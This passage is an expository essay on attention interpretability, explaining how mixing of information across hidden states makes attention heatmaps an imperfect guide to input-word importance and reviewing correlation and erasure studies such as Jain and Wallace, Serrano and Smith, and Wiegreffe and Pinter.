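# Why attention over hidden states is not attention over input words

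## What an attention weight is attached to

Attention is a neural network component, used in almost every current language model, that condenses a sequence of vectors into one by taking their weighted average. In most models, each of these vectors has already absorbed information from other words in the text during earlier processing. The weight at a given position is therefore evidence about the word there only to the extent that the vector still represents that word. Because each position has one weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1, they are easy to draw as a heatmap that shades each word by its weight. Readers tend to assume that the dark words produced the model's answer, even though the vectors at those positions may also carry information from other words.

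### From tokens to a weighted sum

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) describe how simple classifiers process tokens, for example to decide whether a film review is positive. First, a lookup table gives each token a vector, called its embedding, so "film" has the same embedding in every sentence. An encoder then turns the T embeddings of a text into T hidden states, h_1 to h_T, one for each position.

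The encoder Jain and Wallace use most is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions. One LSTM goes from left to right and updates a vector with each token, so its vector at position i depends on tokens 1 to i. A second LSTM does the same from right to left, and the hidden state at position i joins the two vectors. Any token can therefore affect any hidden state. A hidden state's own token is the input token at its position, and mixing is the entry of information from other tokens into that state.

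Attention comes after the encoder. A scoring function compares each hidden state with a query vector, for instance an encoding of the question in a question-answering task. A softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into attention weights α_1 to α_T. The model then forms the weighted sum

c = Σ_i α_i h_i

and computes its prediction from c. The embeddings do not occur in this formula. A token reaches c through the hidden states it has influenced, at its own position and at others, and it also affects the weights, since the scores depend on the hidden states.

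In some models, however, a weight on a position is a weight on the word there. Jain and Wallace also trained an encoder that computes each hidden state from a single embedding. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2016) describes a translation model that computes its scores from averages of five neighbouring embeddings but sums the plain embeddings.

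The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, repeats the attention operation across a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own weights. The model holds one vector per position at every layer, and each head derives a query, a key and a value from that vector. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at the available positions to get the weights, then outputs the weighted sum of the values. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) says the role of attention is to "dynamically mix contextual information" into the current token's representation, so mixing is the purpose of attention in a transformer.

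In models that generate text, position i can use only positions 1 to i. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial, illustrates this with a context of three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". The vector at the final position combines information from all three, and the model uses that one vector to score candidates for the next token. Under this rule, information from the first token can reach every position, while information from the last token can reach only its own.

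A transformer's first layer is a further exception, because its attention weights apply to embeddings. From the second layer on, the weights apply to vectors that the first layer has already mixed.

### Three quantities under one colour

The attention weight on a position, the importance of the hidden state at that position, and the importance of the token itself are three different quantities. One film review in Jain and Wallace's data contains the words "what a waste of time". Their classifier gave the review a score of 0.01, firmly negative, with heavy attention on "waste". Concluding that "waste" was largely responsible for the score, which Jain and Wallace call tempting, treats the three quantities as one.

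An attention weight is a number inside the model, whereas a hidden state's importance depends on how the output would change without it. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, measure importance by erasure: they set the state's weight to zero, rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, and run the final layer again to see how the output changes. Erasing a state with a large weight may change the output very little. The state may closely resemble its neighbours, whose increased weights then make up for its removal, or it may differ from them only in ways that don't affect the final layer's output.

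To find the importance of the own token, one has to intervene earlier, on the input, before the encoder runs. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, review several ways of doing so. One takes the gradient of the output with respect to the token's embedding, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that embedding. Another replaces the embedding with zeros and records the difference,

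f(x_1, …, x_n) − f(x_1, …, x_n with x_i = 0),

where f is the model's score for a class. Both run through the entire computation, encoder included, and so they count every route by which the token reached the output.

Serrano and Smith say explicitly that they test only the link between attention weights and hidden states. They call this the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet, since the hidden states may already differ from the inputs in ways nobody can interpret. A heatmap over words could therefore mislead even if the weights perfectly predicted the importance of hidden states. If the weights fail to predict it, that is a problem for using attention as an explanation, but it is not in itself evidence of mixing.

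### The argument

With these quantities apart, the case against reading weights as word importance is short.

1. An attention weight α_i multiplies the hidden state at position i.
2. The encoder can carry information from other tokens into that hidden state, and from the own token into hidden states elsewhere.
3. The own token's influence on the weighted sum therefore depends on how much of it is present in every hidden state, and on all the weights.
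4. A heatmap shades word i according to α_i alone.

Conclusion: without further evidence, the shading of a word does not measure how much that word contributed to the output.

The first premise is true by definition. The second follows from the design of a BiLSTM, or of a transformer past its first layer, but it establishes only that hidden states can mix information from different words, not how much they do. Recurrent networks may mix rather little. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced the weighted sum over encoder states for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. They expected each state to concentrate on the words around its position, because recurrent networks tend to represent recent inputs better than distant ones.

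Training also affects how much information about other words a hidden state carries. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) includes a toy task on sequences of 40 tokens in which one key word matters. After overlong training with equal weights on all positions, information about the key word had spread to hidden states at other positions. A score intended to reflect the word at each position was highest at the last position, wherever the key word was. The paper still treats the assumption that hidden states are local as accurate enough for its main predictions, so the toy task shows that training can have this effect but not that it usually does.

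The argument shows that the usual reading of a heatmap depends on the premise that each hidden state stands mainly for its own token. It does not refute that premise, but the weights themselves provide no evidence for it. Bastings and Filippova see no reason to use attention weights to find out which input words mattered, because the weights apply to representations that may already have mixed in other words, and other methods measure the words directly. They still regard the role of attention inside a model as a legitimate subject of study.

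### What mixing does to the weights

A linear encoder makes the effect easy to calculate. Let x_j be the embedding of token j, and let each hidden state be a fixed blend of the embeddings:

h_i = Σ_j M_ij x_j.

The number M_ij is the share of token j in the hidden state at position i. The shares are not negative, and each row of M sums to 1. Substituting into the weighted sum and collecting the terms for each token gives

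c = Σ_i α_i Σ_j M_ij x_j = Σ_j (Σ_i α_i M_ij) x_j.

Token j thus enters c with a share of Σ_i α_i M_ij, while the heatmap shows α_j. The two agree for every choice of weights only if M is the identity matrix, meaning there is no mixing. To see why, put all the weight on one position k. The heatmap then shows 1 for token k and 0 for the rest, while the true token shares are row k of M. These match only if row k has a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere, and this must hold for every k. If M is not the identity, the two can still coincide by chance for a particular set of weights.

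Take a text of three words, "the awful film", and this encoder:

| Hidden state at | Share of "the" | Share of "awful" | Share of "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "awful" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "film" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Let the attention weights be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The share of "awful" in the sum is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.51, and the other shares follow in the same way. The table below also gives the result of erasing the position with the largest weight and rescaling the remaining weights.

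| | "the" | "awful" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Token share | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Weight after erasure | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Token share after erasure | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

A heatmap of these weights is by far the darkest at "film", yet about half of what the model passes on comes from "awful", mostly through the hidden state at "film". Erasing that state does not completely remove "film", because the other two states also hold some of it. It also slightly raises the share that comes from "awful".

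The middle column of the first table gives the share of "awful" in the three hidden states as 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. A weighted average of those numbers cannot fall below 0.4 or rise above 0.6, so no set of attention weights can remove "awful" from the sum or raise its share to two thirds.

Suppose a final layer assigns a score of −1 to "awful" and 0 to the other two words, so that a negative total means a negative review. The total is −0.51. Erasing the position at "film" changes it to −0.53, and erasing the position at "awful" changes it to −0.49. The two hidden states therefore matter about equally, and neither matters much, even though the position at "film" has a weight of 0.7 and the position at "awful" has a weight of only 0.2. Setting the embedding of "awful" to zero, with M and the weights held fixed, changes the total to 0, so the token "awful" accounts for the entire score.

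The numbers in this example were chosen to make the heatmap inaccurate. In the hidden state at "film", another token contributes more than "film" itself. The error shrinks in proportion to the mixing. If every hidden state consists of at least 90% its own token, no token's share can differ from its attention weight by more than 0.1, and the heatmap is a fair approximation, at least of what goes into the sum. For a linear encoder, then, the heatmap's accuracy depends on the size of the diagonal entries of M.

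Real encoders are not linear, so all of this is an illustration. A BiLSTM or a transformer has no fixed M, because how much one token affects the hidden state of another depends on the rest of the text. Deleting a word changes both the blending and the attention weights. A hidden state is also not always a sum of separate shares. Jain and Wallace point out that an encoder may represent arbitrary interactions between inputs, and a state that represents "not good" as a unit does not divide cleanly into a part for "not" and a part for "good". The closest thing to M_ij in a real network is a derivative, the response of the hidden state at position i to a small change in the embedding of token j. It holds only near the given text, and it measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as content.

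### Where the point came from

Bahdanau and colleagues introduced both the weighted sum and the practice of reading it as a map of words in the same paper. They wrote that each encoder state contains information about the whole input, "with a strong focus on the parts surrounding the i-th word". They also suggested thinking of a weight as the probability that an output word translates the source word at that position, and they plotted the weights as grids of English against French. The grids looked right; in one, the weights follow the reversed word order from "European Economic Area" to "zone économique européenne".

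Some later translation models produced grids that looked misaligned. To handle unknown words, Gehring and colleagues used the position with the highest weight to choose which source word to look up in a dictionary. In some models with stacked convolutional layers, the highest weight was consistently one word away from where it should have been, so they measured the offset for each model and corrected for it.

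Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found the same displacement in a recurrent model. They counted how often the position with the highest attention weight was the word chosen by fast-align, a conventional program that matches the words of a sentence to those of its translation. The two agreed between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time for five of six translation directions, but only 14.9% of the time for German to English. In the sentence they plotted, every alignment appeared to be off by one position, although the system translated well.

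Koehn and Knowles wrote that they knew of no intuitive explanation for the displacement. They had remarked earlier, however, that recurrent encoding makes each word's representation depend on the entire sentence. This mixing would at least make the displacement harmless if the neighbouring hidden state held enough information about the word, but they did not test this. The other five translation directions count against mixing as an explanation, since the heaviest weight fell on the expected word about three times in four. Some of the remaining mismatches may have nothing to do with mixing, because translating a verb can also require information about its subject and object, as Koehn and Knowles noted.

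Koehn returned to the problem two years later in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019), which identified a separate defect. The model computes its attention weights before it selects an output word, so two rival translations that draw on different source words would get identical weights. The paper's alternative follows the gradient from the chosen output word back to the source embeddings, averaged over copies of the input with random noise added. On German and English, with both directions combined, this cut the alignment error from 36.9 to 23.7 for a recurrent model and from 42.3 to 29.0 for a transformer. Without the noise, the same gradient did worse than attention in both models, with errors of 38.6 and 77.4, so going back to the input words does not by itself guarantee a better alignment.

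In early 2019, Jain and Wallace suspected that the trouble with their BiLSTM classifier came from computing attention weights on hidden states, which all the words may influence, and then displaying those weights over the original words. That August, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) at ETH Zurich took up the point in *On the Validity of Self-Attention as Explanation in Transformer Models*, the first version of a paper they later extended and retitled. They wrote that attention is "not over words but over hidden embeddings". In their example, information about "grass" can enter the vector at the position of "cow" by several paths. A later layer that puts weight on this position then also draws on "grass", even though the weight is labelled "cow".

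Brunner and colleagues listed three common practices that take the label for granted: drawing heatmaps of attention between words, summing the attention a position receives across layers, and training classifiers on a hidden state to study the word at its position. They found that in the language model BERT, the token at a hidden state's own position contributed less than half of that state after the first layer, though it was usually still the largest single contributor. They therefore defended the phrase "contextual word embedding" and the use of classifiers on hidden states, but criticized heatmaps and sums of attention across layers because neither accounts for mixing.

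## Attention weights compared with the importance of words

Jain and Wallace's suspicion about hidden states came out of an experiment. They ranked the words of each test text by attention weight, ranked them again by their effect on the model's output, and checked how far the two rankings agreed. They did this for a BiLSTM, whose hidden states can mix information from different words, and for an encoder whose hidden states cannot, so comparing the two helps show how mixing affects the agreement.

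### The correlation test

Jain and Wallace trained models on twelve tasks. Seven are two-way classification of texts ranging from single sentences from film reviews (19 tokens on average) to hospital discharge summaries (about 2,000). Four are question answering, including three from bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories with questions such as "Where is Sandra?". The last is SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

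The importance of a word was measured in two ways. The first is the gradient, computed with the attention weights held constant so that each word keeps the weight shown in the heatmap. The second is leave-one-out, which deletes the word, reruns the whole model, including attention, and records how much the predicted probabilities change.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings of the same items agree. Take every pair of words and check whether both rankings put the same word ahead. Then

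τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the earlier example of "the awful film", "the" ranks last by both attention weight and token share, but the two rankings order "awful" and "film" differently, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If there are no ties, the fraction of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds here.

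With the BiLSTM, the mean τ between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks and classes, and the mean τ between attention weights and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Every correlation on the long hospital records was distinguishable from zero, but with 2,000 tokens even weak correlations are statistically significant.

### The same test without mixing

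The second encoder, which handles each token alone, is just one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity. The attention layer on top is the same as before. These are some of the mean values of τ:

| Task (class) | BiLSTM, gradients | Word by word, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| SST review sentences (negative) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
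| 20 Newsgroups (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes records (positive) | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Anemia records (acute) | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI task 2 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Attention weights correlate more strongly with gradients in the word-by-word encoder for every task and class that Jain and Wallace list. On 20 Newsgroups, where the model separates baseball posts from hockey posts, agreement rises from 54% of word pairs, which is close to chance, to more than 80%. The rise is smallest on SNLI. For leave-one-out, the correlation is about 0.375 higher on average with the word-by-word encoder.

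Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) found the same gap in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, which applied the gradient test to more hospital records. For predicting which of 25 conditions a patient had, τ was 0.24 with a BiLSTM and 0.89 with the word-by-word encoder. The gap was smallest for patients with complications after knee surgery, where τ was 0.49 and 0.60 respectively.

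A little algebra shows why one would expect this. Suppose the final layer computes a score θ · Σ_i α_i h_i, where θ is a vector of parameters. With the weights held fixed, the response of that score to a small change in the embedding x_j is

Σ_i α_i (θ · ∂h_i/∂x_j).

This sum corresponds to the token share Σ_i α_i M_ij in the linear example. In the word-by-word encoder only h_j depends on x_j, so a single term remains:

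α_j (θ · ∂h_j/∂x_j).

The attention weight is now a factor of the gradient, so part of the high correlation is built into the arithmetic. Leave-one-out behaves in much the same way. Deleting word j from a word-by-word model leaves the other hidden states as they were and only rescales their weights, so the weighted sum c moves by

α_j/(1 − α_j) · (c − h_j),

which again grows with α_j. Deleting the word and erasing the hidden state are the same operation in this model.

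The word-by-word figures are therefore best read as a rough ceiling, the agreement measured when each position holds only its own token. On IMDB that ceiling is 0.65 rather than 1, because a word with a large weight can still have little effect on the score. The BiLSTM's 0.37 looks better compared with 0.65 than with 1, but it is still far lower.

### What else could explain the gap

Most words in a long text have almost no effect on the output, so their order in a ranking by importance is close to arbitrary. Kendall's τ still counts every pair of words equally. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which makes 15,931 pairs. Suppose two rankings have the same top five words in the same order, but each puts the other 174 in random order. Only 880 pairs include a top-five word, so the expected τ is 880/15,931, or about 0.06, even though the rankings are identical for someone who cares only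 about the darkest words in a heatmap.

Jain and Wallace concede that irrelevant words may lower τ, and that agreement on the top few words could be strong. But they give two reasons to doubt that this noise explains their results. First, in the BiLSTM, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, except on SNLI. Noise from irrelevant words ought to have lowered that correlation too. Second, the word-by-word models ran on the same texts, including the irrelevant words, but had much higher τ values.

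The second reply is weaker because the algebra above guarantees some agreement in the word-by-word model, even among words that hardly matter. The first is stronger because it compares rankings within one model, but it isn't decisive. Both importance measures run through the same encoder, which may lead them to rank even the irrelevant words similarly.

The encoders also differ in ways other than mixing. They were trained separately, and the word-by-word encoder has no access to word order. Jain and Wallace report that it classified about as well as the BiLSTM but did markedly worse at question answering. The most striking change in the table, the rise from 0.17 to 0.84 on bAbI task 2, therefore compares the BiLSTM with a model that is worse at the task. The IMDB comparison is fairer because IMDB is a classification task.

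The BiLSTM hardly needs attention on 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, retrained it with equal weights on all positions, and its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped the dataset because, they argued, weights a model doesn't need can't be used to test attention as explanation. That is reasonable if the question is whether attention can ever explain a prediction. But mixing may be one reason equal weights do so well. If every hidden state already carries the topic of the post, it makes little difference which ones get the most weight.

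On hospital records, Jain and colleagues found that attention raised the performance of their recurrent models by roughly 10 points of AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones), yet the gap between encoders remained. Their baseline was a recurrent network without attention rather than one with equal weights, so the two checks differ slightly. Still, idle attention layers are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

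Another possibility is that the BiLSTM's weights don't reflect the importance of the hidden states. If so, they wouldn't reflect the importance of words even without mixing. The correlation test compares the weights directly with the importance of words, so it can't distinguish this possibility from mixing. However, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, found that higher weights in a BiLSTM tend to go to hidden states with more information about the output.

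Changing the hidden states while keeping a recurrent encoder would give more direct evidence. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* by training one-directional LSTMs with an added penalty for hidden states that point in similar directions. The attention weights then correlated better with gradient-based importance, while accuracy on IMDB fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. This supports the view that the poor correlation comes from the hidden states rather than the importance measures. It doesn't prove that the hidden states mix information from different words, because they can be similar for other reasons, and the penalty may change more about a model than how far information about each word spreads.

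Hidden states mix information from several words, and this mixing is the most likely main cause of the gap between attention weights and word importance. It would produce such a gap on every task, whereas each rival explanation covers only some tasks. How much of the gap it accounts for is unknown.

### A BiLSTM's weights on a word-by-word model

Jain and Wallace also shuffled the BiLSTM's attention weights, or searched for very different ones, and often got nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied mainly to those experiments and called the correlation results convincing. But their own additional test gives the best evidence from this debate that attention weights do carry information about words.

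They first trained an ordinary BiLSTM with attention and recorded its attention weights for every text. Then they built a second classifier that passed each embedding separately through one small layer, so the output at each position contained no information about its neighbours. This classifier predicted the class from a weighted sum of these outputs. In the main condition, it had to use the BiLSTM's recorded weights in both training and testing.

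In the first of three other conditions, all positions had equal weights. In the second, the word-by-word model learned its own attention weights. In the third, the weights came from an "adversary", a BiLSTM trained to give the same predictions as the original while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The table gives F1 scores, with the scores of the BiLSTMs themselves for comparison.

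| Model | Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| BiLSTM | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| BiLSTM | Its own | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
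| Adversary BiLSTM | Its own | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |

On all four datasets, the word-by-word model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. The gain over equal weights is very large for diabetes, where a few words in a long record reveal the diagnosis, and small for SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter report one score per condition, so the SST margin of 0.007 over the model's own weights could be due to chance, though the other three datasets show a difference in the same direction.

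In the word-by-word model, a large weight on a position can only amplify the word at that position. If the BiLSTM had weighted positions because their hidden states held information from other positions, those weights would have amplified the wrong words, and the word-by-word model should have scored lower with them than with equal weights. It scored higher, so the heavily weighted positions must, on the whole, hold words that are themselves useful for the task. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the mixing argument, which holds that a weight has nothing to do with the word at its position.

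It doesn't follow that the weights explain the BiLSTM's decisions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights encode "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent", but an explanation of a particular decision has to depend on the model, because two models can reach the same answer from different words. For example, a weight on "waste" may be a good guide to the sentiment of a review even if the hidden state at "waste" carried information from "boring", three lines earlier, and the BiLSTM got its answer from that.

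The weights can also pass context from the BiLSTM to the word-by-word model. Suppose the BiLSTM's hidden states encode that a review is negative, and the scoring function favours any negative word in the review. The word-by-word model would receive a large weight on a negative word and classify the review correctly, even if that word had no part in the BiLSTM's decision. An F1 score is also calculated over a whole test set, so it doesn't measure how many individual heatmaps are wrong.

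On IMDB, the word-by-word model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, well below its score with equal weights, so those weights mostly favoured unhelpful words. Yet the adversary itself scored 0.905 with the same weights, as good as the original BiLSTM. On SST, the word-by-word model scored 0.592 and the adversary 0.815. The information the adversary used can't have come only from the words at its heavily weighted positions, so it must have reached those positions from other words. The adversary's BiLSTM therefore mixed information across positions on a large scale, but its training rewarded it for moving its weights elsewhere, so this doesn't show that BiLSTMs ordinarily mix as much.

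Anemia is the exception, since the adversary's weights worked as well there as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to a dataset skewed towards positive cases and to records in which a few words determine the classification. It was hard to shift the adversary's weights away from those words, and they ended up closer to the original's than on the other datasets.

Jain and colleagues tried roughly the reverse on their hospital records. They replaced a trained BiLSTM's attention weights with word scores from a logistic regression, which ignores context. AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission and from 0.86 to 0.81 for the 25 conditions, and rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for knee surgery. These results could mean that positions stay tied to their words, since weights chosen for words also work on hidden states. They fit equally well with a model that is not very sensitive to its weights,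 because the new weights often differed a good deal from the learned ones.

### The test on transformers

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues repeated the correlation test on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. They used five newer importance measures, including Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the tested model's outputs on many partly masked copies of the text. A transformer has many sets of attention weights, so they used a method called attention rollout to combine the weights from all layers into one score per token.

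For DistilBERT, the mean τ between these attention scores and the importance measures ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 across five datasets. Leaving aside two pairs that share most of their method, the importance measures agreed no better with each other, with values from 0.00 to 0.29. Even two measures that both approximate SHAP values never scored above 0.18 with each other. The low values for attention are therefore not a clean replication of the earlier result.

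Jain and Wallace's best reply to the charge of noise therefore fails, at least for transformers. The reply still works for the BiLSTM on IMDB, where the importance measures agreed with one another at 0.56 or more and with attention at only 0.20 to 0.25. In DistilBERT, the measures also disagree with one another, so their disagreement with attention doesn't set it apart. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation. They show a sentence for which most methods produce similar heatmaps although the average τ is 0.01. Rank correlation had the same weakness in the calculation with five top words.

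Their experiment also provides little evidence about mixing in particular. It has no word-by-word control, and its scores come from attention rollout, which is already meant to correct for mixing, so they are not the weights that a heatmap of one layer would show. Any test that takes gradients as its standard is also open to Bastings and Filippova's objection that one could use the gradients themselves instead.

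Later work mostly tests whether importance scores predict the effects of deleting tokens, rather than correlating rankings. *Contribution Weights* (2026) removes tokens from language models in order of importance and measures how much the models' prediction error rises. On both mathematics problems and web text, the paper's own measure identified important and dispensable tokens more reliably than attention-based scores did. However, the paper seems to choose the tokens separately for each layer, which would make this more a test of positions inside the model than of input words.

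*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports the most favourable recent result for attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted to predict how much less likely a model's answer becomes when part of its input is deleted. Averaging the attention weights over all heads often gave quite inaccurate predictions. So they learned a coefficient for each head from a set of real deletions, and scored the parts of new inputs by the weighted total of the heads' attention. These scores were about as accurate as those from methods that carry out many deletions for every new input.

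In one example, the language model Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football report. One head in layer 19 puts large weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances that appear in the answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 weight seemingly unrelated parts of the report most heavily. If a sum of raw attention weights, each multiplied by a coefficient for its head, can predict the effect of deleting text, then in the heads with large coefficients, the hidden state at each position must still be fairly closely tied to the text at that position.

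How closely attention weights track the input depends on the size of the pieces the input is divided into. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow a piece to be a token, a sentence or a paragraph. When it is a sentence, information can move between its words without affecting the score, so predictions for sentences can be accurate even when neighbouring words mix a good deal. The coefficients matter too. You can't tell from a head's weights alone whether they track the input, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to delete text to find out.

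## Erasing the most attended hidden states

The correlation test left open whether attention weights misrepresent how much the hidden states themselves matter, so Serrano and Smith tested this by erasure. They erased the hidden states with the largest weights in trained text classifiers and counted decision flips, which are cases where the model's top-ranked class changes. They also repeated the test with encoders that draw on more or less context, which is the part of their work relevant to mixing.

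### Models and procedure

The classifiers sort texts from four datasets. They assign Yahoo Answers texts to one of ten topics, IMDB film reviews to one of ten ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews to one of five ratings. The average text length ranges from 73 words (Amazon) to 395 words (IMDB).

Half of the models are flat attention networks, which have a single attention layer over all the words of a text, like Jain and Wallace's classifiers. The other half are hierarchical attention networks, which condense the words of each sentence into one vector and then apply a second attention layer to the sentence vectors. Serrano and Smith erase only at the last attention layer, so a position in a hierarchical network is a whole sentence. The average number of sentences per text ranges from 4 (Amazon) to 16 (IMDB).

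Serrano and Smith trained flat and hierarchical networks, each with a recurrent encoder that reads in both directions, a convolutional encoder or no encoder. The convolutional encoder computes each hidden state from a token and the two tokens on either side of it. Without an encoder, a flat network applies attention directly to the embeddings, and a hierarchical network applies it to sentence vectors that contain nothing from other sentences. Two network types, three encoder options and four datasets make 24 models.

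Each erasure sets one or more attention weights to zero, rescales the rest and reruns only the final layer, changing the output probabilities from p to q. The encoder doesn't run again, so the other hidden states keep whatever the word at the erased position contributed to them. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, giving the final layer an input unlike anything in training.

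Serrano and Smith compare p and q by checking for a decision flip and by computing the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ_k p_k log(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ_k q_k log(q_k / m_k), with m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2,

which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

Erasing a single state i moves the weighted sum c by α_i/(1 − α_i) · (c − h_i). The same formula described deleting a word from a word-by-word model, but for erasure it holds with any encoder. Erasing a state with a large weight can therefore have little effect if h_i is close to c.

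### One weight at a time

Serrano and Smith first erased the state with the largest weight and, separately, another state chosen at random. In the vast majority of texts, erasing the largest weight changed the output probabilities more. The exceptions were mostly texts in which the two weights were nearly equal. But the difference in effect was often close to zero even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4.

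These are the decision flips for the hierarchical networks with a recurrent encoder, in percent of test texts:

| Dataset | Both erasures flip | Only the largest weight flips | Only the random weight flips | Neither flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 2.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two erasures flips the decision, it is usually the one that removes the largest weight, so the weights are better than chance at picking out a state that matters. The margin is widest on IMDB and narrowest on Amazon. But neither erasure flips the decision in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts. Serrano and Smith found this startling because these networks typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. An average Amazon review has only about four sentences, yet erasing the most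 heavily weighted one leaves the predicted rating unchanged in roughly nine reviews out of ten.

### Erasing in ranked order

Erasing one hidden state is rarely enough to flip the decision, so Serrano and Smith erased states in order of attention, highest first, until the decision flipped, and recorded the fraction they had removed. If the ranking is good, this should take only a few erasures. Ideally, they would have compared the result with the smallest set of states whose removal flips the decision, but a text with T states has 2^T subsets, far too many to try. They therefore compared attention with three other rankings. If erasing states in the order given by one of these flips the decision sooner, there is a smaller set than the one found using attention.

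One of the alternatives is a random order. Another ranks the states by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the last ranks them by the product of this gradient and the weight. Since the final layer is linear with a softmax on top, the gradient has a simple form. If θ_k holds the final layer's parameters for class k, and k is the winning class, then

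∂p_k/∂α_i = p_k (θ_k · h_i − Σ_j p_j θ_j · h_i).

The factor p_k is the same for every state. The bracketed term measures how much more h_i contributes to the winning class's score than to the classes' scores on average. Unlike an attention weight, this term can be negative.

An example with invented numbers shows why the sign matters. Suppose three hidden states have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and favour the winning class over the only other class by −1, 3 and 1. The total lead is −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.6. Erasing the state with weight 0.5 raises the lead to 1.1/0.5 = 2.2, because that state favoured the losing class. Erasing the state with weight 0.3 as well leaves a lead of 1, so the decision is unchanged even with one state left. The gradient ranking instead starts with the state that has a lead of 3. Erasing it changes the total lead to −0.3/0.7 ≈ −0.43, which flips the decision after one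 erasure.

In the real models, erasing hidden states in order of attention often flipped decisions sooner than erasing them in random order, but ranking them by gradient clearly worked better. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed a smaller set than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient usually worked slightly better still.

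Attention does compare well with gradients when only the top-ranked state is erased. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the state with the largest attention weight flipped more decisions than erasing the state with the largest gradient. For the flat recurrent network on IMDB, the rates were 14.6% and 11.0%. Attention falls behind mostly on texts where both rankings need several erasures to flip the decision.

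How much this counts against attention depends on how importance is defined. Serrano and Smith count a hidden state as important if the winning class depends on it. They acknowledge a looser definition, under which the most heavily weighted states should be those that push hardest towards any class, not just the winning one. By that definition, the state with weight 0.5 in the example would be correctly ranked first.

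### What the encoders reveal

None of these results shows mixing, since the attention ranking can fail even if every hidden state holds only its own token. The rarity of flips doesn't show mixing either, because flips are also rare in the flat networks without an encoder, where mixing is impossible. In those networks, neither erasure flipped the decision in 71.0% of Amazon reviews and 92.4% of Yahoo questions, and the other two datasets fell in between.

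The evidence for mixing comes from comparing different encoders on the same dataset. Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders spread the useful information from a few words across many hidden states. If so, erasing a few states should do less damage to a recurrent network than to one whose hidden states each draw on fewer words.

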